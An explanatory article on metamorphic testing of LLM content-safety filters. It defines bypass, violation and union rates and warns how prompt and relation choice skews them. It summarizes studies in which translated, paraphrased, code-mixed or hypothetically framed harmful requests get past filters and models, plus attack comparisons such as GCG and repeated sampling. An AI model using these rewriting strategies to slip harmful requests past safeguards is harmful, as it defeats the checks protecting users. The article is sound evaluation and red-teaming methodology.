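# Metamorphic testing of LLM content-safety filters: choosing relations and base prompts, and reporting every result

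## Safety filters and the idea of metamorphic testing

A content-safety filter is a classifier that examines a prompt on its way to a large language model (LLM), or the model's answer on its way back, and either flags the text or lets it pass. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for checking programs whose correct output is hard to determine. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. To test a filter this way, the tester rewrites a harmful prompt so that the request stays harmful and checks whether the filter still flags it. The results of many such checks can be summarized as the percentage of rewritten prompts that get through, which depends on the tester's choices as well as on the filter.

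### What a filter does

An input filter checks the user's prompt before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user receives it. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, most closed models served through an API (the interface by which customers' software sends requests to a model) have safety mechanisms like these built in. Developers who build on open models usually have to add their own.

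Typically the classifier computes a score for the text, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to break the filter's policy. The filter blocks a text x if its score s(x) is at least a threshold t. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.90 and a reworded version scores 0.60. The filter blocks both if t = 0.5 but only the original if t = 0.7, even though the classifier is the same. A tester often cannot see the scores or the threshold. François and colleagues point out that some commercial APIs return no probability scores. With only the decision, the tester cannot tell a prompt that scored just below the threshold from one that scored near zero.

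A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also more harmless text. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that it had tuned the models' safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The next version of the same models shows how much can depend on a filter. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted individuals and organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model can do, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against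 known flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, in a test setting that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic gives no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers fired consistently across all the capability tests and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled the requests instead. A member of the public who found a wording that the classifiers missed would reach the stronger model, and only that model's own training could then prevent misuse.

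Developers train LLMs to decline harmful requests, and when a model declines, the refusal is part of its answer. A filter is a separate classifier that can stop an exchange regardless of how the model would have answered. Anthropic evaluates the model and its classifiers separately. It found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but this result doesn't show how well the classifiers work.

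The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 operate in two stages. First a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. The system then combines the probe's verdict with that of a second LLM, which Anthropic trained as a classifier, to decide whether to block the conversation. The probe is not entirely separate from the model, since it needs the model's activations to run. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Users may receive an answer to a request the filter blocked or a refusal of one it passed, so a tester cannot reliably infer the filter's decision from the response and needs a record of the decision itself.

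Anthropic has since changed the safeguards again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, describes the same arrangement of one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic maintains that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That may well be true, but the fall in blocks can't confirm it, because the count includes both harmful requests that the filter rightly stopped and harmless ones that it wrongly stopped. The count drops when a classifier becomes more accurate, but also when someone simply raises the threshold. To tell which happened, a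 tester has to send the filter prompts that are known to be harmful, in their original wording and in others, and see whether it still blocks them.

### The oracle problem and the sine example

A test needs a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative, the oracle can be a set of hand-written labels. The oracle problem arises when no such reference exists or when it costs too much to produce. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains why LLMs have made this problem worse. Their behaviour is so sensitive to phrasing, and their failures can be so sparse, that a tester may need millions of inputs to gain real confidence, and hiring people to label them all is often not feasible.

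The standard illustration comes from arithmetic. Suppose a program computes sin x to 100 significant figures, and a tester wants to know whether its result for x = 1.234 is right. A pocket calculator confirms the first few digits, about 0.9438, and is no help with the rest. But the sine function has a property that holds for every x:

sin(π − x) = sin x

The tester therefore also runs the program on π − 1.234 and compares the two results. If they differ by more than rounding can explain, the program has a fault. The tester can detect this fault without knowing the correct value, but cannot tell from the comparison which result is wrong.

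T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report and called the property that links the runs a metamorphic relation. Terragni writes it as an implication, Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that if the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. In the sine case, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁), where f is the function the program computes. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which Chen co-wrote, surveys 93 studies and gives a more general definition. For a program f that maps inputs X to outputs Y, a metamorphic relation is a relation R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ over two or more inputs and their outputs. Some of the n inputs are source inputs, from which the tester constructs the rest, called follow-up inputs.

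A test then has four phases. The tester generates source inputs, transforms them into follow-up inputs, runs the program on all of them, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. In the survey's language example, a sentiment classifier receives a sentence calling a film good, then the same sentence with "excellent" in place of "good". The label should not change. If it does, the classifier has a fault, whichever label is correct.

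Zheng and colleagues stress that a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition of correctness. It is not sufficient. In the sine example, a program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x. A violation therefore proves that something is wrong, but a test without violations proves only that the program is consistent in the respect the relation covers.

### From sine to a safety filter

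For a filter, f(x) is either block or pass. Let x be a harmful prompt and T a way of rewriting prompts. The relation is that if f(x) = block and T(x) still carries the same harmful request, then f(T(x)) should also be block. For example, T might change the prompt's language or format without changing what the user is asking for.

Nobody knows the hundredth digit of sin 1.234 in advance, but the tester of a filter chooses the original prompts because they are harmful, and so knows from the start that the filter should block them. With a metamorphic relation, the tester doesn't have to label the rewrites as well. Applying 20 ways of rewriting to 100 harmful prompts produces 2,000 new prompts, each with the same expected decision as its original. Terragni considers this the method's main economic advantage, because the tester defines a relation once and can then use it as the oracle for any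 number of tests.

The expected decision carries over only if the rewritten prompt is still harmful, and automatic rewriting doesn't reliably ensure this. Terragni and his group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three LLMs, using relations from ordinary language tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. They examined 937 of the violations by hand and judged around 62% to be real faults. In the others, for instance, the transformation had shifted the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. Differences between acceptable outputs rarely arise with a filter, because it outputs only yes or no, but shifts in meaning still do. If a rewrite garbles a dangerous request into a harmless one, letting it pass is correct, and a tester would be wrong to count it as a failure.

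A useless filter can also satisfy the relation. One that blocks everything never violates it, so testers also put harmless prompts, called benign controls, through the same rewrites to measure wrongful blocking. The relation also holds for a filter that passes everything, because the condition f(x) = block is never true, so testers have to record the decision on every original prompt as well as on the rewrites.

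### A grid of three prompts and two relations

A *base prompt* is an original harmful request before any rewriting. A *metamorphic relation*, or *relation* for short, pairs a change to the input with the change, or lack of change, that the tester expects in the filter's decision. Applying one relation to one base prompt produces a *follow-up prompt*. A *cell* is one combination of base prompt and relation, run on one filter in a fixed configuration. The *grid* is the set of all cells formed by combining each chosen base prompt with each chosen relation. A *slip* is a harmful prompt that the filter lets through.

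The configuration belongs in the definition of a cell because the filter can make a different decision on the same prompt after a change of threshold or version. Anthropic's general-access model went through three versions, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, between June and November 2026, and the company adjusted the safeguards during that time, so a cell from June is not evidence about the filter in November.

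The table below shows invented results for three base prompts. Prompts A, B and C stand for requests that the filter's policy forbids, and relations 1 and 2 stand for any two ways of rewriting a prompt that preserve the request.

| Base prompt | Original wording | Relation 1 | Relation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | blocked | blocked | passed |
| B | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| C | passed | passed | passed |

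Three base prompts and two relations make six cells, plus a column for the original wordings. If all six follow-up prompts are still harmful, three of them are slips, one for prompt A and two for prompt C, which gives a bypass rate of 50%. Prompt C also slips in its original wording, so the rewriting is unlikely to have caused its two follow-up slips. Whether to count them is one of the choices that can change the rate calculated from the same grid.

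The same table also shows the central problem with this kind of test, which is that whoever picks the prompts and relations can make the rate high or low. Using only relation 1 would give one slip in three cells, or 33%, and using only relation 2 would give 67%. Leaving out prompt C lowers the rate to 25%, while testing prompt B alone gives 0% and prompt C alone gives 100%. Adding two relations that the filter handles without error would also lower the rate to 25%, with the same three slips in twelve cells. A developer who wants a low rate and a critic who wants a high one can therefore both get it without falsifying any results. The same thing can happen unintentionally if a tester habitually uses familiar prompts.

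Failure rates can vary widely between relations. Terragni and his group implemented 36 relations and found an average failure rate of 18%, with individual relations as high as 80%. They tested language tasks, so the spread may differ for safety filters. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations of their own. In an evenly weighted set of five, a single relation with an 80% failure rate adds 16 percentage points to the average.

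## Deciding what the bypass rate measures

A tester could report several different, correct rates from the invented grid of prompts A, B and C. The rates differ because they count different things, so the tester has to decide what question the test should answer before choosing one.

### Five rates from one grid

Suppose a grid has n base prompts and m relations. Let bᵢ equal 1 if base prompt i slips past the filter in its original wording, and 0 otherwise. Let sᵢⱼ equal 1 if the follow-up prompt made from base prompt i with relation j slips past the filter, and 0 otherwise. Some rewrites lose the harmful request, so let vᵢⱼ equal 1 if the tester has checked that follow-up prompt and found it still harmful, and 0 otherwise. A cell with vᵢⱼ = 1 is a *valid cell*.

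| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base slip rate | Σᵢ bᵢ / n | Share of base prompts that slip without any rewriting |
| Bypass rate | Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼsᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ | Share of valid follow-up cells that slip |
| Violation rate | Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ(1 − bᵢ)sᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ(1 − bᵢ) | The same share, but only among cells whose base prompt the filter blocked |
| Worst single relation | maxⱼ (Σᵢ vᵢⱼsᵢⱼ / Σᵢ vᵢⱼ) | Bypass rate of the relation with the most slips per valid cell |
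| Union rate | Σᵢ uᵢ / n, where uᵢ = 1 if bᵢ = 1 or any valid follow-up of prompt i slips | Share of base prompts that slip in at least one form, the original included |

The bypass rate and the violation rate are easy to confuse. If every cell is valid, a simple equation connects them:

bypass rate = (1 − B) × V + B × P

Here B is the base slip rate, V is the violation rate, and P is the share of follow-up prompts that slip among those whose base prompt also slipped. If the filter blocks every base prompt, B is 0 and the bypass rate equals the violation rate. If the filter misses many base prompts and also misses their rewritten versions, the bypass rate can be high while the violation rate is close to zero.

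Adding a relation to the grid can raise or lower the bypass rate, depending on how well the filter handles that relation, but it can never lower the union rate or the bypass rate of the worst single relation.

### Consistent decisions that are wrong

A relation that requires the same decision for a base prompt and its rewrite holds whenever the two decisions match. If both prompts are harmful and the filter passes both, the relation still holds, so the violation rate includes neither failure.

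*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an idea of how often a relation can hold when the model's answer is wrong. It compares the relations' verdicts with human labels across 560,000 tests of language models. In about 27% of the tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the relation held. In another 10% or so, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore flagged only a little over a quarter of the tests that began with a wrong answer. They also flagged about 11% of all tests in which the original answer was right, and checking the original answers against their labels would have missed these.

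More direct evidence comes from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which tested six open guard models, language models trained to work as filters. The models judged answers rather than prompts. Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased each answer and counted a label flip if at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of a 0.5 threshold from the original. Depending on the model, between 36% and 75% of the answers it had rated confidently unsafe had such a flip. Several of these percentages are round numbers, which suggests that few answers were rated confidently unsafe.

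They then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. Using the average of the paraphrases' scores as the training target often reduced label flips the most, but it also shifted the scores towards "safe". Some of the retrained models no longer rated any paraphrase confidently unsafe, and Pinneri and Louizos call such a model "robust in a trivial sense". With this target, accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers fell by an average of 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. A more cautious target reduced flips less in borderline cases but raised accuracy by more than 2%. A developer who looked only at the flips might have chosen the less safe filter.

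Some published tests discard the base prompts that the filter misses before calculating any rate. *MTTM* (2023), a metamorphic test of text moderation software, kept only the original toxic texts that the software flagged. It then divided the number of misclassified rewrites by the total number of rewrites, which gives a violation rate. For Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic text, this procedure discarded 369 of 537 sexual messages, or 69%. One relation had a violation rate of 8.3% on the remaining 168, which is about 14 messages. If the 369 discarded messages had also passed after the same rewriting, Perspective would have missed 71% of the full set.

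*MTTM* aimed to find texts that could newly evade moderation, so it made sense to remove the original messages that the filter had already missed. Some of the 369 messages may not have broken any rule that Perspective enforces. But a reader who sees only the 8.3% would have no reason to suspect that Perspective had let most of the original messages through.

### From a slip to a harmful answer

When a prompt slips past an input filter, it reaches the model, which may still refuse. If the model complies, an output filter may stop the answer. The share of harmful prompts that end in a harmful answer is therefore

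a × c × d

where a is the share of prompts that slip past the input filter, c is the share of those that the model answers harmfully, and d is the share of those answers that slip past the output filter. With a = 20%, c = 10% and d = 50%, for example, the user receives a harmful answer to 1% of the prompts, although the input filter's bypass rate is 20%.

A tester can't safely take c from a separate evaluation of the model, because the prompts that slip past a filter are not a random sample of harmful prompts. An unusual wording that confuses the filter may also confuse the model, making c smaller than in the separate evaluation, or it may defeat both for the same reason, making c larger. To measure c, the tester has to send the prompts that got past the filter to the model and examine the answers.

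If a tester records a block whenever the user receives no harmful answer, the model's refusals improve the filter's score. If a developer later attaches the same filter to a more compliant model, users could receive harmful answers far more often than in the test.

### One attempt compared with 392

Much of the evidence on rewriting comes from tests of whole systems. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are invalid because researchers use one name for several quantities. For example, the quantities often differ in how many attempts the attacker gets.

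Their first example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The first attack, Generation Exploitation, changed the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Huang's group sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the attack counted as a success if a second model judged that answer harmful. The second attack, GCG, optimised a string of text appended to the request over 500 steps, then generated a single answer. Huang's group reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

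Chouldechova and colleagues point out that 392 attempts can make almost any attack look strong. Suppose a request has only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time. The probability of at least one harmful answer in 392 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The comparison therefore can't establish which attack is better. A fairer comparison would give GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings it produced during optimization.

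They also tested whether the settings mattered, taking 49 answers to each of the same 100 prompts under each setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single attempt stayed around 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the output more random.

Both results can be true because the average doesn't show how the chances of success differ between prompts. If two of ten prompts always succeed and the other eight never do, the average success rate for one attempt is 20%, and the share of prompts that have succeeded at least once is still 20% after 49 attempts. If all ten prompts instead have a 20% chance on each attempt, the average for one attempt is the same, but almost all of them will have succeeded at least once after 49 attempts.

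In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat without an attack, using 160 prompts from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues that compared 17 attack methods. They sent each prompt unchanged 50 times, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was harmful according to their judge model. Chu's group had reported 31% for the unchanged prompts with a single attempt, and 88% for the best attack with about 50 attempts. Most of the other attacks scored below 60% on Llama 2 7B Chat. The two groups used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable, and some of the 160 prompts weren't clearly harmful. Even so, much of the attacks' apparent strength may have come from repetition.

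The rates from a filter grid differ in the same way. The base slip rate allows one attempt per request. The union rate allows m + 1, one with the original wording and one with each relation. The worst-single-relation rate also allows one attempt per request, but the tester picks the relation after seeing which one bypassed the filter most often. Chouldechova and colleagues note that both the union rate and the worst-single-relation rate generally grow with the number of relations to choose from. A filter with a 30% union rate from fifty relations is therefore much stronger than one with the same rate from five.

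### The same 370 requests in five forms

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison of a single wording with several. The experiment tested language models, not separate filters, so its percentages are rates of harmful answers and don't directly measure how often a filter would be bypassed. However, it has the structure of a metamorphic grid, and its results show how much the rates from one grid can differ.

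They took 370 harmful requests from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and prepared each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by machine translation into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical framing. They wrote all 1,850 prompts in advance so that every model received the same text. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, the least random setting. A separate model, Claude, judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it gave useful help with the harmful request.

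| Model | Original form | Union of five forms | Worst single form | Union minus worst form, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 13.5% | 3.3 (1.6 to 5.1) |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 5.4 (3.2 to 7.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 15.1% | 5.4 (3.0 to 7.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 14.9% | 12.9 (9.5 to 15.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 20.0% | 5.1 (3.0 to 6.8) |

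The percentages show how many of the 370 requests received a harmful answer. Zhou and colleagues count the original among the candidates for the worst form, so the two rates can be equal, as they are for both Gemini models. For every model, the union was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the rate for any one form. Subtracting the original rate from the union gives the share of requests that failed only after rewriting, which ranged from about 5% to 13%.

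The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show most clearly why the choice of rate matters. The model gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the original requests. Each of the four rewritten forms produced fewer, about 9% on average, so by that average rewriting made the model safer. But 27.8% of the requests received a harmful answer at least once, because different forms drew harmful answers to different requests.

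No form was the most dangerous for all the models. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewritten form with the original for each model, and only six of the 20 differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Five of the six were reductions in harmful answers. The only increase was for GPT-4o-mini with the Chinese translation, where 24 answers changed from safe to unsafe and two changed from unsafe to safe. These tests could detect only large effects, so the other 14 results don't show that the forms made no difference.

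The higher union might have come from having five chances to fail rather than from the rewriting. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running the original form five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The wording of the answers often varied, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe on either model. This is good evidence that rewriting caused the new failures in those two models. They didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. The result also depends on the temperature. Repeated runs added no failures at temperature 0, but Chouldechova's group reached 83% by repeating unchanged prompts at temperature 2.0.

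Failures in the five forms overlapped. If they had been independent, the unions would have been between 26% and 58%, well above those observed. On average, one form found 53% of the requests in the union and three forms found 85%. These figures don't show that three relations are enough for any test, because three of the four rewrites relied on the same Chinese translation software and the set was not a sample of all possible wordings.

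Some rewrites also weakened the request. The judge found that 92% to 94% of the translated, mixed and paraphrased prompts kept their harmful intent, but only 82% of the indirect ones did. Excluding the prompts that had lost their intent lowered the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly, to 25.9%.

The experiment also gives a reason not to count every non-refusal as harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 63.2% of the mixed English and Chinese prompts and gave harmful help with 6.5%. At least 30% of its answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful, so counting them as harmful would have overstated the harm several times over.

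### Where selection enters

Researchers make many defensible choices when they collect and analyse data, known as researcher degrees of freedom. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes p-hacking, in which an opportunistic researcher tries one reasonable choice after another until the result is statistically significant, then reports only that result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which concerns using LLMs to label research data, distinguishes p-hacking from choosing a model configuration that produces the desired data in the first place, and the risks from the two practices add up.

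In a filter test, the tester shapes the data by choosing prompts, relations, thresholds and repeats, and shapes the analysis by choosing a denominator and a headline figure.

Testers can select prompts and relations gradually. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) describes researchers who modify prompts until the output fits an existing hypothesis, and warns that they may do so without realising it. A filter tester might similarly adjust a rewrite several times, keep the first version that gets past the filter, and enter it in the grid as one relation, leaving the earlier failed attempts unreported. A developer can do the reverse by dropping relations that the filter handles badly, perhaps on the grounds that they are unrealistic.

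A stricter threshold also lowers the bypass rate, so the rate is of little use without the benign control results at the same threshold.

Repeated runs matter when a filter's decision on the same prompt can vary. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failed tests until each had run ten times. Around 62% failed in at least six runs, but only 28% failed in all ten. Counting every test that failed at least once would therefore give more than three times as many failures as counting only those that failed every time. Before seeing the results, a filter tester should decide whether a prompt that gets through in one of ten runs counts as a bypass.

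Changing the denominator can change a rate even when the filter's decisions stay the same, as when *MTTM* removed base slips. Invalid cells also distort the bypass rate. They inflate it if they count as slips when the filter passes them, and lower it if they stay in the denominator when the filter blocks them.

Papers often headline the highest error rate they found. The abstract of *MTTM* gives an error rate of up to 83.9% for Google's software. That figure came from one relation on abusive language, and another relation on the same task gave 19.4%. *MTTM* also left out of its results table a relation that none of the software failed, although the text mentions it. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) used 14 relations, and its abstract also gives "up to" figures, ranging from 16.7% to 51.1% for five commercial products. A maximum is a legitimate answer to some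 questions, but it tends to be too high when each estimate is noisy. Suppose 20 relations all have a true bypass rate of 10%, and a tester tries each on 50 prompts. If the results are independent, the highest measured rate will typically be about 18% by chance.

Readers could correct for such selection if they knew how many attempts the tester had made, but they usually don't. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study this problem in public rankings of language models. They cite a case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one ranking platform before a release and published the best. Because the number of hidden variants is normally unknown, they calculate how many it would take to make a published lead statistically unconvincing. That number depends on how similar the variants are. In their illustrative scenarios,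 27 related variants inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similar relations should likewise inflate a maximum less than unrelated ones, but readers can't estimate by how much without knowing which relations the tester tried and dropped.

Preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis beforehand, is the traditional remedy. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* explains that it is weak here because anyone with access to a released LLM can run the whole analysis, revise it, and only then register a plan. The same is true of a filter that testers can query freely. As the title suggests, the commitment means more if researchers make it before the model exists. For a filter, that would mean fixing the grid before the developer releases the next version.

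### Which rate answers which question

A buyer who wants to know whether a filter enforces its policy on plainly worded requests needs the base slip rate. A high rate suggests that the filter doesn't recognise some requests as harmful, and making it less sensitive to wording won't fix that.

The violation rate is useful to a developer who wants to know how often rewriting undoes a correct block. It is risky for comparing versions of a filter, because the base decisions can differ between versions, which changes the denominator. Suppose a new version also passes prompt A in its original wording, and nothing else changes in the grid of prompts A, B and C. The violation rate falls from 25% to 0%, although the filter has become worse. The developer should therefore report the base slip rate alongside the violation rate.

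The bypass rate estimates how often rewritten harmful requests get past the filter, provided that people use the relations in about the same proportions as the test grid. An ordinary grid gives every relation roughly equal weight, but real users may paraphrase often and rarely use some of the other relations. In that case, the tester needs to weight each relation by how common it is in real traffic before using the bypass rate to make predictions about that traffic.

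A tester worried about a single trick that spreads online and works for many requests should look at the relation with the highest bypass rate. The tester should then measure that relation again on new base prompts, since its rate on the original ones is likely to be too high.

The union rate is the share of harmful requests that a user could get past the filter by trying every form in the grid. It counts requests rather than attempts, so a union rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of attempts succeed. A real attacker can also try wordings outside the grid, so the true share for these requests could be much higher.

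## Choosing the harmful base prompts

The choice of base prompts can sway the rates. To limit this, the tester can first write down the policy the filter is meant to enforce, divide it into categories and severity levels, and set a quota for each. The tester can then draw the prompts by a stated rule and freeze the list before running any filter on it.

### From a written policy to a frozen list

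Whether a request is harmful depends on the policy. A filter for a children's app may have to block sexual content that a filter for adult fiction should pass. The tester therefore needs written rules specific enough that two people would usually agree on whether a request breaks them. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the AI testing organisation MLCommons, shows roughly how detailed the rules should be. It describes acceptable and unacceptable answers for each of 12 hazard categories. For instance, an answer about violent crime may describe the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. These rules apply to answers because the benchmark tests whole chatbots. For an input filter, the tester has to draw the same line between requests.

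The tester should also record the policy's date. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times, and Chouldechova and colleagues had to use an older version to judge a set of prompts written when that version was in force.

The prompts should then represent the whole policy, but many testers use whatever is at hand. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took all their test items from readily available datasets (convenience sampling), and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Only 17.1% drew any items at random. A convenient dataset reflects the purpose it was made for. In the paper's example, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. The paper recommends random sampling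 or stratified sampling, which means dividing the possible items into groups and drawing at random from each.

To draw a stratified sample for a policy with five categories and two levels of severity, a tester might collect about 60 candidate prompts for each of the ten groups. Two reviewers check every candidate against the written policy, without seeing any filter's decision, and discard those that don't break it. The tester removes near-duplicates, numbers the remaining candidates, and uses a random number generator with a recorded seed to draw 20 from each group, plus five reserves in case a prompt later proves faulty. This gives 200 base prompts. To show later that nobody has altered the list, the tester can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file but doesn't reveal the prompts.

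Equal quotas make it easier to compare categories, but they also affect the overall rate. Suppose a filter has a bypass rate of 5% in category A and 40% in category B. With equal quotas, the overall rate is 22.5%. If 90% of the prompts come from category A, it is 8.5%, and if 90% come from category B, it is 36.5%. In general, the overall bypass rate for k categories is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where rᵢ is the bypass rate in category i and wᵢ is that category's share of the valid cells. No set of weights suits every purpose, so the tester should state the quotas and give the rate for each category.

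Filters do differ this much between categories. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned more than 150 policy documents into over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules. They had language models write texts that break or respect the rules, then tested 19 filters. For each category they report an F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. On categories from Instagram's policy, the average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

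The choice of categories can also change how a new version of a filter compares with an old one. On hate speech alone, the fourth version of LlamaGuard, Meta's series of open filters, has a slightly lower F1 than the third (0.734 against 0.777). On misinformation, F1 rises from 0.045 for the first version to 0.692 for the fourth.

A low score in one category may reflect harder prompts rather than a weakness in the filter. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers rarely calibrate difficulty across categories, so a test may be much harder in one category than in another. Some categories in GuardSet-X may have subtler examples than others.

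### Working from the developer's own claims

A developer's documents are another starting point, since they often state what a system refuses to do. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) present LEST, a method that turns such statements into tests. They applied it to the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in three areas: self-harm and mental health, violent and otherwise harmful content, and fairness. LEST tests whether a model refuses, but its way of selecting prompts would also work for a separate filter.

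Software picked out relevant sections of the system cards and extracted 178 possible claims. Three researchers decided by majority vote whether each one asserted something about the model. They excluded plans, example prompts and descriptions of evaluation methods, which left 56 claims. The researchers judged that 29 of these could be checked by sending prompts and reading the answers.

The researchers took their prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and selected 97 that fit the three areas. They linked a request to a claim only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that the model's answer would be evidence about the claim. A shared topic wasn't enough. By this standard, the 97 requests covered only 17 of the 29 claims. A tester who matched requests to claims by topic alone could easily have missed that the other 12 were uncovered.

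The researchers also had to decide whether a harmful answer would contradict each claim. For example, it would not contradict the claim that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts. For 11 claims, refusal was the right behaviour to test, and nine of these had at least one matching request. LEST reports the other two as "not covered", and it reports "no counterexample observed" when a claim has matching requests but the test finds no failure. Filter testers need the same distinction for each rule in a policy, because a rule with no base prompts and a rule that the filter enforces perfectly both produce zero slips.

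Of the 27 claims that LEST couldn't test, six concerned one component or configuration of the system in isolation. Moshood and colleagues give guardrails and system prompts as examples. A tester who can record a filter's decisions directly could test some of these claims.

A policy based only on the developer's claims is narrow, though. All 25 claims that LEST identified for GPT-5.5 were about violent and harmful content, so a test built only from them would include nothing on self-harm or fairness. A developer who promised less would also face an easier test. It makes more sense to take the categories from the full policy and use the claims to check for gaps.

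### Requests that break no policy

One faulty base prompt invalidates the results of every relation applied to it. Suppose a tester applies 20 relations to 100 base prompts, ten of which are harmless. A perfect filter passes those ten in every form, so the tester wrongly counts 200 bypasses in 2,000 tests, a bypass rate of 10%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this fault in the 160 prompts that Junjie Chu's group had used to compare attacks. Chu's group took its 16 categories from the usage policies of large companies and used ten prompts for each. The group reported that attacks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with OpenAI's policy and judged that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two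 were clearly allowed.

Most of the ten prompts were questions about whether the model could do something, such as generate campaign materials, without naming a campaign or an audience. In the sample answers that Chu's group published, Llama 3 refused the one prompt that was a clear violation. The adult-content category had similar problems. For example, one of its prompts was a request for tips on using dating apps.

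Reviewers can catch many such prompts by imagining a fully compliant answer and asking whether it would break the rule. A prompt that leaves out essential details often fails this check, because the model can reply only with generalities or a question. Testers can exclude borderline prompts or group them separately, but they should decide before seeing any results, because afterward it is too easy to call a prompt borderline just because it got past the filter.

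### Extreme prompts and near-duplicates

To avoid borderline cases, a tester may include only blatant requests. Kang and colleagues note that several well-known public sets, including HarmBench and AdvBench, consist mainly of explicit requests that rarely challenge a filter.

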